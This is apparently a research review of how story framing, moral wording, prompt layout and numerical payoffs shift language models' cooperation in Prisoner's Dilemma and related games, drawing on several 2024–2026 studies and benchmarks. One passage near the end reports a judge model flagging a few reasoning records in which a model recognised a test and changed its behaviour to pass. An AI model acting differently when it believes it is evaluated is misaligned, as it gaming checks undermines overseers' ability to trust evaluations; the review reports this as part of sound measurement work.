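When only two of the five stories are compared, story has more weight than payoffs in all three models, including GPT-4. But payoffs had more than twice the weight of story in GPT-4 when all five were included. The measures are not identical, but the result reverses mainly because the two stories are very different and GPT-4 treated the other three much like the business story. An experimenter could get either result from the same model by choosing which stories to include.

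The choice of payoffs affects the comparison in the same way. Lorè and Heydari's games include both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Harmony, for which game theory predicts opposite choices, so there was ample room for payoffs to make a difference. Four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma would have left much less room. Game theory indicates which payoff changes should matter, but there is no comparable theory of how much two stories differ.

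Survey researchers have a related problem, but they can often solve it by weighting respondents to match a real population. Luchman analyzed political party affiliation among about 52,000 Americans and found that sex ranked just above employment status as a predictor. When he weighted the respondents to match the population, the order reversed. Nobody has a list of the situations in which people will ask language models to cooperate, or knows how common each one is, so giving five stories equal weight is a choice made for convenience. A company that plans to use a model only in business negotiations could sensibly ignore the friends story.

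### When a story cancels the payoffs

Lorè and Heydari's regression has no interaction terms, so it assumes that a change of game has the same effect in every story (before the conversion to a probability). This assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a model cooperates in 10% of Prisoner's Dilemmas and 90% of Harmony games when the story is about business, but in 50% of both when the story is about a game of chance. The payoffs then have no effect in the second story. Average cooperation is 50% in each story, so a regression without interactions would at best predict 30% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 70% in Harmony for both stories. Dominance analysis would give the story a score of zero, even though the payoffs affect cooperation in one story and not the other.

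GPT-4's results in the friends story cause a subtler problem, because the regression can fit them quite well. On the logit scale, going from 1% cooperation to 99% is an increase of about 9.2. Suppose that moving from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony adds 9.2, and so does moving from the business story to the friends story. The regression then predicts 1% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 99% in Harmony for the business story, and 99% and almost 100% for the friends story. These predictions are close to GPT-4's actual rates, even without an interaction term. But the regression gives the payoffs the same effect in both stories, when they hardly mattered in the friends story.

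Lorè and Heydari write in their preprint that GPT-4 in the friends story "will always choose to cooperate regardless of the game", but later that its preferences between games are "never fully erased or supplanted", even in that story. The second claim may be true of some underlying tendency, but the differences between games in that story were not statistically significant. The first description is the useful one for anyone relying on the model's choices. The payoff score of 0.631 combines four stories in which payoffs decided almost all of the model's choices with the friends story, where they had almost no effect.

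### Tests of differences between rates

Lorè and Heydari also compared cooperation rates two at a time, testing whether each gap was larger than chance would produce. These tests preserve detail that a single score loses. When they held the game fixed and changed the story, GPT-4 played Harmony identically in all five stories, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it cooperated significantly more in the environmental and friends stories than in the other three. LLaMa-2 cooperated less in the business story than in the summit and team stories, and the gap was significant in every game but the Prisoner's Dilemma.

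A significance test shows whether a difference exists but is a poor guide to its size. With 300 runs per condition, a difference between 0% and 2% is significant at the 5% level, while one between 50% and 57% is not. With 3,000 runs, even a 3-point difference near 50% would be significant. GPT-4's rates are often close to 0% or 100%, where very small differences can be significant, so not all of its significant results indicate meaningful changes.

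Counting significant results would be no better for ranking the two factors. With five stories and four games, there are 30 pairs of games to compare within stories and 40 pairs of stories to compare within games. There would therefore be more chances to find a significant difference between stories even if neither factor had any effect.

### What a fair comparison would report

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full table of cooperation rates, with the number of runs behind each rate. Readers can use it to compute every measure discussed here, except the dominance scores in studies that use additional predictors, and they can leave out stories irrelevant to them.

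Studies should next report the story effect for each payoff structure and the payoff sensitivity within each story, both in percentage points. Averages should use the size of each change regardless of direction, so that a rise in one game doesn't cancel a fall in another. If researchers also want a single number for each factor, variance shares are a reasonable choice, provided that the interaction has its own share. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* also divides the variance in its results among factors. The shares should appear alongside the percentage points because they don't show how much the results vary overall. Story accounts for 87% of the variance for GPT-3.5 and 41% for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5's total variance is small and GPT-4's is nearly 14 times as large.

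Researchers should repeat the comparison without the most influential story and explain why they chose their stories and payoffs. A version with no story and one with no stated payoffs would give each factor a baseline. Researchers should word each story in several ways, as Robinson and Burden did in their experiment.

Margins of error should also reflect those wordings. Luchman's Stata command can estimate the margins by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing data and repeating the analysis on each. Redrawing whole stories rather than individual answers would better indicate whether the ranking would hold for a different set of stories, but five stories are too few for this to work well.

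## How far does cooperation move when only the story changes?

In models released since GPT-4, changing the story has moved average cooperation by anywhere from less than 1 percentage point to 48. The size of the shift depends on the model and on whether researchers swapped an enemy for an ally, added a moral reason to cooperate, or reworded the rules of the game.

### Six thousand generated stories

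Robinson and Burden used a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. They kept these payoffs fixed and varied the story's topic (ten topics, from fifth-century diplomacy to sport), its world (real or imaginary) and the relationship (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances). They gave each model 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations and showed each story twice, for a total of 12,000 prompts per model.

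Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote the stories in batches of ten. Without guidance it soon repeated characters and plots, so before each batch Robinson and Burden gave it one-line summaries of its earlier stories and told it to write something different. To discourage memorised answers, they also told it to leave out the payoff numbers. They then gave the stories to Llama itself, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each model for a decision and a justification.

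They set the temperature to 0, at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the cooperation rates reflect differences between stories, with very little randomness. The table gives the rates as percentages. A model that always took the dominant action would score 0 in every row.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relationship** | | | |
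| Allies | 72 | 65 | 54 |
| Neutral acquaintances | 61 | 53 | 49 |
| Enemies | 44 | about 48 | 40 |
| **Topic** | | | |
| Global politics, 21st century | 70 | 74 | 75 |
| Politics | 71 | 64 | 63 |
| Business | 67 | 63 | 54 |
| Global politics, 20th century | 59 | 57 | 48 |
| US politics in 2020 | 55 | 56 | 49 |
| International business | 53 | 58 | 47 |
| Social events | 66 | 48 | 45 |
| Global politics, 5th century | 58 | 50 | 41 |
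| Sporting events | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| US business | 43 | 38 | 30 |

Replacing enemies with allies raised cooperation by 28 points in GPT-4o, about 17 in Claude and 14 in Llama. (Claude's rate with enemies was calculated from its other averages.) For Claude and Llama, the story's topic mattered more than the relationship. Llama cooperated nearly three times as often in stories about present-day world politics as in stories about sport.

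The topic labels should be read with some caution, though. "Business" and "US business" are almost the same topic, yet all three models cooperated 24 or 25 points less in the US business stories. Llama probably wrote different sorts of plot under the two headings, and all three models reacted to the plots. The American setting alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

On average, cooperation rates barely differed between real and imaginary worlds, with a gap of 0 points for GPT-4o, 1 for Llama and 4 for Claude. But these averages combine large effects in opposite directions. In stories about allies in the fifth century, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time when the world was real and 37% when it was imaginary, and the other two models' rates fell by similar amounts. Robinson and Burden mention a reversal in stories about politics between allies, although their description of its direction contradicts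 itself.

A fall of 61 points over 100 stories on each side is far too large to be chance, even for an example that stands out among 30 such comparisons. The cause is less clear, because the two sets of stories were written separately and differ in much more than whether the setting is real or imaginary. In one imaginary story about allied rulers, the cooperative action is to develop elemental magic and the selfish one is to study ancient artefacts. Neither option sounds friendly or treacherous. If many imaginary stories were like this, models may have cooperated less because the cooperative action was harder to identify.

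Swapping the answer letters reversed the decision in 15% of stories for Claude and Llama and 21% for GPT-4o. Models usually cooperated less when cooperation was option B, and in five combinations GPT-4o's cooperation rate dropped by more than 30 points. The published averages balance the two orders, so option order does not distort them.

### How much the broad categories predict

Robinson and Burden also tried to predict each decision from the topic, the world, the relationship and which letter stood for cooperation. They trained a standard classifier on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. It was right 74% of the time for Llama, 71% for Claude and 70% for GPT-4o, compared with about 53%, 55% and 59% for always guessing the model's more common choice.

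The broad features of a story help predict cooperation but leave much of it unexplained. The classifier's Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability of cooperation and the outcome (1 for cooperation, 0 otherwise), was between 0.17 and 0.19. That is roughly a quarter to a third lower than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

A second classifier used the stories themselves, which a small language model had converted into 384 numbers each. Accuracy rose from 74% to 82% for Llama and slightly for the other models. Robinson and Burden conclude that their four facts capture most of what is predictable, and suspect that the randomness of language models limits further prediction. But there is little randomness in the answers at temperature 0, so much of the unexplained variation probably comes from details of plot and wording that neither classifier captured.

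The improvement may also be partly artificial. Each story appears twice in the data, and Robinson and Burden describe a random split but don't say whether they kept the two versions together. If they did not, most test stories had a near-copy in the training set, and the text-based classifier could do well by matching the two.

GPT-4o cooperates with allies 72% of the time across a large collection of stories. For anyone choosing a model, that rate is a poor guide to what GPT-4o will do in one particular negotiation.

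### Are the stories really Prisoner's Dilemmas?

Since these stories only imply their payoffs, a change of story could easily change the game too.

The example that Robinson and Burden chose for their main text shows the problem. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, must decide whether to lend to developing countries on strict conditions (the cooperative action) or on flexible terms. The World Bank faces the same choice. From her side, the outcomes are:

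- both strict (R): moderate success in promoting economic stability, and a sense of cooperation;
- only the IMF flexible (T): a short-term gain in influence;
- only the IMF strict (S): frustration, and doubts about the strategy;
- both flexible (P): serious difficulty in reaching their goals, and a strained partnership.

The story is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the official prefers a brief gain in influence (T) to moderate success (R), and a general failure that damages the partnership (P) to being frustrated on her own (S). If she cares about economic stability, she could well prefer R to T, and she might also prefer S to P. The text supports any of the four games, depending on how a reader ranks each pair.

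| | Both flexible is better than strict alone (P > S) | Strict alone is better than both flexible (S > P) |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence is better than shared success (T > R)** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift |
| **Shared success is better than influence (R > T)** | Stag Hunt | Harmony |

A model might also ignore the strategic side altogether and answer according to its views on development lending, where "flexible" has an obvious appeal.

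The eight further stories in the appendix vary a lot in quality. Two give the full payoff ranking. The story about magicians describes a substantial gain for T, a moderate gain for R, a slight gain for P and a significant decline for S. The story about Apple and Google assigns "happiness levels" of 5, 3, 1 and 0, although the generator had instructions not to state the payoffs. The other six leave gaps in the ranking. When the prime ministers of New Zealand and Sweden decide whether to endorse a US presidential candidate, the story mentions no gain for the one who stays neutral while the other endorses, so there is no visible temptation to defect. When a Roman emperor and a Persian king choose between armies and economic investment, both get "moderate growth" whether they both arm or both invest.

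This weakens the claim that models depart from rational play, because cooperating may have been the best reply to the story as written. Its effect on the gap between allies and enemies is harder to judge. Llama was given the relationship when it wrote each story, and may have made cooperation between allies sound more rewarding, which would exaggerate the gap. But in two of the printed stories about enemies, mutual defection means ruinous competition or all-out war. If that makes mutual defection the worst outcome, the game becomes Snowdrift, where cooperating is the best reply to a defector. This would encourage cooperation with enemies and shrink the gap.

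Many of the stories were recognisable, since between 16.5% and 70.5% of the justifications, depending on the model, mentioned game theory or the Prisoner's Dilemma by name. Decisions varied just as much in those answers as in the rest. But while Cobben and colleagues tested whether readers could recover the intended payoff ranking from their scenarios, Robinson and Burden describe no such test. Their 28-point difference for GPT-4o is best read as the combined effect of a new relationship and any change it made to the implied payoffs.

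### Adding a moral reason to cooperate

MoralSim, the experiment in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, avoids much of this ambiguity by putting numbers in the prompt. In one version, the model runs one of two technology companies and chooses each month whether to train its product on data that respects users' privacy or violates it. If both companies respect privacy, they split the month's new users evenly. If only one violates it, that company gets 75% of them. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the month's new users to 60, again split evenly. Assuming a normal month brings 100 new users at a profit of 1 each, the payoffs are T = 75, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 25, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

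The models also played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of a sum of money to put into a shared pot. The pot grows by some factor and the players divide it equally, whatever each put in:

> payoff = money kept + (factor × total contributions) / number of players

With two players and a factor of 1.5, each dollar contributed returns 75 cents to each player. The contributor is 25 cents worse off and the pair is 50 cents better off, so contributing nothing is the dominant action even though both players would gain if both contributed everything.

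Each game came in a neutral version and three moral ones. The moral versions concerned privacy, honest reporting of earnings under a signed contract, and the choice between a clean and a polluting way to make a household cleaner. Unlike Lorè and Heydari's prompts, MoralSim's set no explicit goal such as getting the highest score. The models played repeated rounds against a programmed opponent that either always cooperated or always defected. In half of the setups, the game ended early if the model's earnings fell below a threshold. These variations gave 32 setups, each run five times.

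A model's score is the share of rounds in which it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or the average share of its money it contributed in the public goods game. These are averages over both games for seven of the nine models.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
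| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

The remaining two, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, also cooperated more in the moral versions, and V3 cooperated more than R1 in both conditions. All nine models therefore shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. GPT-4o, Llama and o3-mini all cooperated about 20% of the time in the neutral version. In the same moral settings, GPT-4o cooperated 68% of the time and the other two just under 50%. A model's behaviour in a neutral game thus seems to be a poor predictor of how far a story can shift it.

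Most models cooperated more under the contract than when the issue was pollution, and least when it was privacy. This order is surprising because polluting and misusing data harm outsiders, while misreporting earnings harms only the business partner. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* suggests that the difference comes from the players' relationship, since they are partners under the contract and competitors in the other two settings. This explanation fits the pattern with allies and enemies. But the contract also involves a promise, and the experiment has no version in which the players are partners without one.

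All the models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because the public goods game allows partial contributions. When the researchers counted only full contributions, GPT-4o's score dropped markedly, but the scores of Llama and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed.

### What MoralSim's importance shares measure

To compare the influences on each language model, the researchers trained a random forest, a statistical model, to predict the scores from the experimental conditions. They then shuffled one condition at a time and measured how much less accurate the predictions became. Accuracy drops more when the shuffled condition matters more. The table gives each condition's share of the total drop for four language models, with the three moral settings added together. R² is the proportion of the variation in scores that the forest could predict.

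| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral setting | 57% | 21% | 42% | 39% |
| Type of game | 26% | 28% | 53% | 31% |
| Opponent's behaviour | 15% | 37% | 9% | 22% |
| Threat of early ending | 2% | 14% | −3% | 8% |
| R² | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

These are shares of predictive importance, which are not quite the same as shares of the variance. A negative share means that shuffling slightly improved the predictions by chance, so the true importance is probably about zero. Llama's column deserves little weight because the forest could predict only a quarter of the variation.

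MoralSim can't show that story outweighs payoffs in GPT-4o or that the reverse holds for Llama, because "type of game" doesn't isolate the influence of payoffs. Keeping everything is the dominant action in one round of the public goods game, just as defecting is in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a player who looked only for the dominant action would treat the two games alike. The games also differ in their wording and in the choices they allow. MoralSim has no counterpart to Harmony, in which a payoff-driven model should switch to cooperating.

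*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* includes a check on wording. The researchers took two of the 32 setups, paraphrased each prompt three times, and gave the results to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Cooperation changed by an average of 1.8 points, compared with GPT-4o's rise of 48 points, so an accident of phrasing is unlikely to explain GPT-4o's response to the moral settings. However, the test covers only two models and two setups, and later work on other models found that much smaller edits can have very large effects.

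### The same rules in different words

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, made a much smaller change to the story. They had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in every version, and described the rules in three ways:

- The canonical version names the game and calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect".
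- The moralized version drops the game's name and offers a choice between cooperating fairly with the other person and exploiting them for personal gain.
- The risk version describes cooperating as safer but vulnerable, and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

The risk version is misleading because cooperating can earn 0 points in a round, while defecting never earns less than 1. All three told the model to maximise its total points, and a separate instruction told it to be strategic and look for patterns to exploit. The next table gives the change in cooperation from the canonical version in percentage points, based on 30 games per version. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

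| Model | Moralized version | Risk version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3* | +4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2* | −6.7* |

Only GPT-5.2 cooperated much more when the alternative was described as "exploiting" someone. Leaving out the game's name probably doesn't explain the increase, because the risk version also leaves it out and had no clear effect on GPT-5.2. Gemini cooperated less, but its results varied too much between games to rule out chance.

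GPT-5.2 also earned 0.42 points more per round in the moralized version, since two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1. In theory, players who know that the tenth round is the last should defect in it. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can then change the tenth, they should defect in the ninth too, and so on back to the first. Two players who ignore this reasoning and cooperate earn more than two who follow it, so more cooperation here need not mean that the model gave less weight to points.

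Playing against a copy of itself can also magnify a story's effect on a model, because each player reacts to the other's moves. Ye and colleagues tested this with four programmed opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and one that copies the model's previous move. The moralized version changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 11.7 points on average, ignoring direction, against these opponents, compared with 19.3 against its copy. Claude Haiku's cooperation changed more against the programmed opponents (5.8 points) than against its copy (less than 1 point).

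The experiment's most striking result came from a change in formatting, not in the story. When Ye and colleagues turned the instruction about being strategic from a short paragraph into a bulleted list, GPT-5.2's cooperation with its copy fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. A small table with nearly the same phrases as the bullets brought cooperation back to 97%, so the bullets' slightly different wording is unlikely to explain the drop. Switching from paragraph to bullets also lowered cooperation by 78 points in Claude Haiku and 36 in Gemini, but by only 1 in DeepSeek.

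This layout effect is about four times as large as the 19.3 points the moralized version added to GPT-5.2's cooperation, so it's hard to treat that increase as a stable property of the model. Cooperation in the canonical version can't have been above 80.7%, since adding 19.3 points would otherwise take it past 100%. Yet in the layout test, with the same paragraph and payoffs, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time. Some other difference between the two prompts must have accounted for at least 17 points. One possible cause is the instruction to maximise total points, which appears in the canonical rules but not in the basic prompt for two players.

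The same researchers, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), had presented some of these results earlier in a position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, which used the same game, four models and number of runs. *The Butterfly Effect* describes the earlier results as a selection from the same simulation settings, so the two papers count as one body of evidence on how wording affects cooperation. The position paper's abstract attributes shifts of up to 76 points to the layout of the instruction and the description of the game together, but the 76 points come from the layout alone. It also says that moralized wording raises cooperation most consistently, but this holds mainly for GPT-5.2.

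### Story effects by model

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B appear in both of the larger experiments. For both models, cooperation changed about 15 to 20 points more between MoralSim's neutral and moral versions than between enemies and allies in the other experiment. The story clearly had a large effect even when the payoffs were stated. But the experiments also differ in their games, number of rounds and the moral content of their actions, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of stating the payoffs.

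The table gives the main effects in percentage points. For Robinson and Burden, the effect is the change from enemies to allies. For *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, it is the change from the neutral version to the average of the three moral versions, and for Ye and colleagues, it is the change from the canonical version to the moralized one.

| Model | Source | Change in cooperation | Payoffs in numbers? |
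|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Robinson and Burden | +28 | No, with rare exceptions |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Robinson and Burden | about +17 | No, with rare exceptions |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Robinson and Burden | +14 | No, with rare exceptions |
| GPT-4o | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +48.0 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +43.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +28.8 | Yes |
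| o3-mini | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +26.8 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +21.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +12.3 | Yes |
| Qwen-3-235B | *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* | +7.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | Ye and colleagues | +19.3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ye and colleagues | +2.2 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ye and colleagues | +0.8 (not significant) | Yes |
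| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ye and colleagues | −9.0 (not significant) | Yes |

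## What happens when payoffs are given as numbers or the story is removed?

Most recent language models defect almost every time in a Prisoner's Dilemma that consists only of payoffs. Some of the same models cooperate almost every time when the game comes with a story. Adding numbers to a story also makes models less cooperative on average, though the effect is much smaller.

The fullest evidence comes from GT-HarmBench, Cobben and colleagues' benchmark of high-stakes scenarios. They presented each game in three versions: a story that ranks the outcomes in words, the same story with numerical payoffs, and the payoffs alone.

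### Building and checking the scenarios

Cobben and colleagues started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways in which AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went through its 1,612 usable entries and picked out 604 in which several parties' choices affect one another. It then matched each entry to all the games that might fit, out of six:

- the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken (another name for Snowdrift);
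- No Conflict, which resembles Harmony;
- Coordination, in which the players only need to make the same choice;
- Battle of the Sexes, in which they want to match but disagree about which choice is better.

GPT-5.1 wrote a scenario for each of the resulting 1,816 pairs of a risk and a game. Each scenario contains two first-person accounts of about 300 words, one from each player, and a separate set of numerical payoffs. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a psychiatrist and a colleague run the same drug trial at different hospitals. The psychiatrist would most like to rush patients through the consent forms while the colleague stays strict. The next best outcome is for both to stay strict, then for both to rush, and the worst is to be the only strict one.

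GPT-5.1 also graded the scenarios from 0 to 10 for realism and for fit with the intended game. Cobben and colleagues kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 on both. This filter removed 2% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 35% of the Stag Hunts.

The three versions are comparable only if the words and the numbers describe the same game. The two readers agreed on 26 of 30 stories, far more than expected by chance, but this measures their agreement with each other, not with the intended game. A program checked the numbers, but not the text, in all 1,535 scenarios and found the right ranking in 1,530 (99.7%), including all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. The evidence that the text matches the numbers therefore comes mostly from GPT-5.1, which both wrote and graded the stories. Still, the published examples state their rankings much more plainly than most of the stories Robinson and Burden printed.

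### Welfare-maximising play and equilibrium play

Each model reads the two players' accounts separately and recommends an action for each player. Cobben and colleagues report two measures of the resulting pairs of actions. Welfare-maximising play is the share of scenarios in which the pair gives the two players the highest total payoff. Equilibrium play is the share in which the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

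In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the stories, GPT-5.2 had both players cooperate in 59% of scenarios and both defect in 21%. Its two answers differed in the other 20% or so, which means about 69% of its answers were cooperative.

Equilibrium play is a poor measure of strategic skill in Chicken, so the Chicken results are harder to interpret than the Prisoner's Dilemma results. Equilibrium in Chicken requires one player to give way and the other to press on. A model that sensibly advises both players to give way therefore scores zero, while a model that flips a coin scores 50%. In a third of the Chicken scenarios, the equilibrium outcome also ties for the highest total payoff, so the same pair of actions can count both as equilibrium play and as maximizing the total payoff.

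### Adding numbers to the story

When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points across 14 models, and welfare-maximising play fell by 10.6 points. In theory, the numbers should make no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the stories already rank the outcomes and the numbers add only the sizes of the gaps between them.

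The effect varied widely between models. Welfare-maximising play fell by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. It hardly changed in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. These differences are too large to be sampling noise. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 models five times on 278 of the stories, a model's overall score typically varied by less than 2 points.

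Grok 4.1 Fast moved the other way, probably mainly because of Chicken, where its welfare-maximising play rose from 54% with the stories to about 92% with the payoffs alone. It had little room to become less cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both of its players cooperated in only 2% of the stories.

### Removing the story

In the third version, the model sees only a payoff matrix with actions called A and B. Mean equilibrium play across the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas was 91.2%. The table gives percentages for each model. The payoff-only figures come from adding the published changes to the story scores, so they could be off by a percentage point.

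| Model | Both cooperate: story | Both cooperate: payoffs alone | Both defect: story | Both defect: payoffs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 0 | 21 | 100 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 27 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 0 | 20 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 29 | 5 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
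| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 0 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 0 | 51 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 0 | 65 | 93 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Twelve of the 14 models defected on both sides at least 93% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 changed the most, from almost always cooperating to always defecting. Grok and DeepSeek changed little because they mostly defected in the stories too.

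Welfare-maximising play across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken was about 23 to 26 percentage points lower without the story than with it, depending on how the two games are weighted. Adding numbers while keeping the story produced a bit less than half of that drop. (The two comparisons cover slightly different sets of models, because Gemini 3 Pro's provider withdrew it before the payoffs-only runs.) Nearly all of the change came from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, welfare-maximising play was 77% with the stories and about 79% without them.

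In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a plain one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. Eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, defected essentially every time. GPT-4o was again the exception, sometimes cooperating and sometimes defecting.

### Reading payoffs and acting on them

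Working out which action has the higher payoff is different from choosing that action. A model that cooperates in a story may have failed to identify defection as the higher-payoff action, or it may have identified it and cooperated anyway.

The best evidence that a model can understand payoffs without acting on them comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It defected in every Prisoner's Dilemma given only as numbers, so it could use them. But when the same numbers appeared next to a story, its choices barely changed from the story-only version, in which both of its players cooperated 75% of the time. It also identified the equilibrium 87% of the time in a separate test by Cobben and colleagues, so its cooperation is unlikely to come from an inability to read payoffs.

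The evidence that models understood their incentives is weaker for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which also hardly reacted to added numbers. GPT-4o's answers to the bare Prisoner's Dilemma were close to random. It identified the equilibrium only 53% of the time, and Llama did so 47% of the time. Either model may have misread the game, or may have favoured mutual cooperation even without a story. Both also showed large story effects in the experiments by Robinson and Burden and in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, so those effects don't clearly show a model understanding its incentives and disregarding them.

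A perfect score in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't prove that a model used the payoffs either. Llama 3.2 3B always defected there, but it also chose the worse action in all 28 bare No Conflict games. Its results across the six games look as if it gave the same letter every time. The other 13 models chose the better action in 96% or more of the No Conflict games, so they were at least responding to the numbers.

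The models could still have used a shortcut. One is to pick the action with the largest number, which might explain GPT-4's choices in Lorè and Heydari's experiment. This gives the right answer in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and No Conflict, but in Chicken it makes both players crash, and most models gave way. Another is to avoid the action with the smallest number, which works in those three games but leads to hunting hares in the Stag Hunt. The two Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash both gave way in Chicken and hunted the stag about 90% of the time, so neither shortcut explains their choices.

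Models can also fail to act on their own conclusions in games without a moral story. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes two gaps in abstract games, between a model's observations and its beliefs, and between its beliefs and its actions. Both gaps remained when the researchers reworded repeated games as a chief executive's financial decisions, keeping the payoffs and history of play the same.

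### Do numbers suggest a textbook exercise?

Cobben and colleagues suggest that visible payoffs switch models to more self-interested reasoning. One possible cause is that a payoff matrix looks like a textbook problem, and the textbook answer to a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. A model might give that answer in an exercise without being inclined to defect in a realistic situation.

Models rely partly on recall to handle such problems. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook matrix games and a sharp drop on newly generated ones. The numbers in GT-HarmBench's matrices vary widely, but its 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas share the most famous payoff ranking in game theory, so a model could recognise the game without solving it.

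A language model acting as judge examined 2,666 records of reasoning and flagged only nine (0.34%) in which a model recognised a test and changed its behaviour to pass. But models may still have treated the payoff matrix as an exercise, which they could do without trying to pass a test.

### Harms that the payoffs leave out

The two players in the psychiatrist's dilemma are doctors, but patients are most at risk because they may suffer serious side effects if both doctors rush the consent process. Other scenarios put workers, voters or the public at risk. The matrix includes payoffs only for the two players, so "welfare-maximising" play doesn't account for anyone else's welfare.

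A model that recommends strict consent may be protecting the patients, who are absent when only the payoff matrix is given. This could explain much of the difference between the story and the payoffs alone. It can't easily explain why adding numbers to the story reduced cooperation, because the patients were still there. The numbers may have drawn attention away from the patients, or made it clear that the choice was supposed to depend on the players' own interests.

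The existing data would allow a rough test of whether harm to outsiders drives cooperation. GPT-5.1 rated each scenario's severity from 1 to 10, and if harm to outsiders matters, models should cooperate more in Prisoner's Dilemmas with higher severity scores. But the scores have no independent validation, and they don't separate harm to outsiders from harm to the players.

### Roles and the names of actions

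In the stories, a narrator such as a defence minister describes a decision, and the model recommends an action on the narrator's behalf. The bare matrix has no narrator to advise. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, came closest to testing the influence of roles separately. They kept the story and varied whether each player had a description of its character and motives, and whether it saw the payoffs.

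Their 53 scenarios are about environmental policy, with four players: an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In 12 of them, the equilibrium is for all four to take the environmentally harmful action. Four copies of Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs when they saw the payoffs and had no role descriptions, and copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did so in 65%. The rate was close to zero when the models had role descriptions or couldn't see the payoffs. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B didn't reach this equilibrium in any condition.

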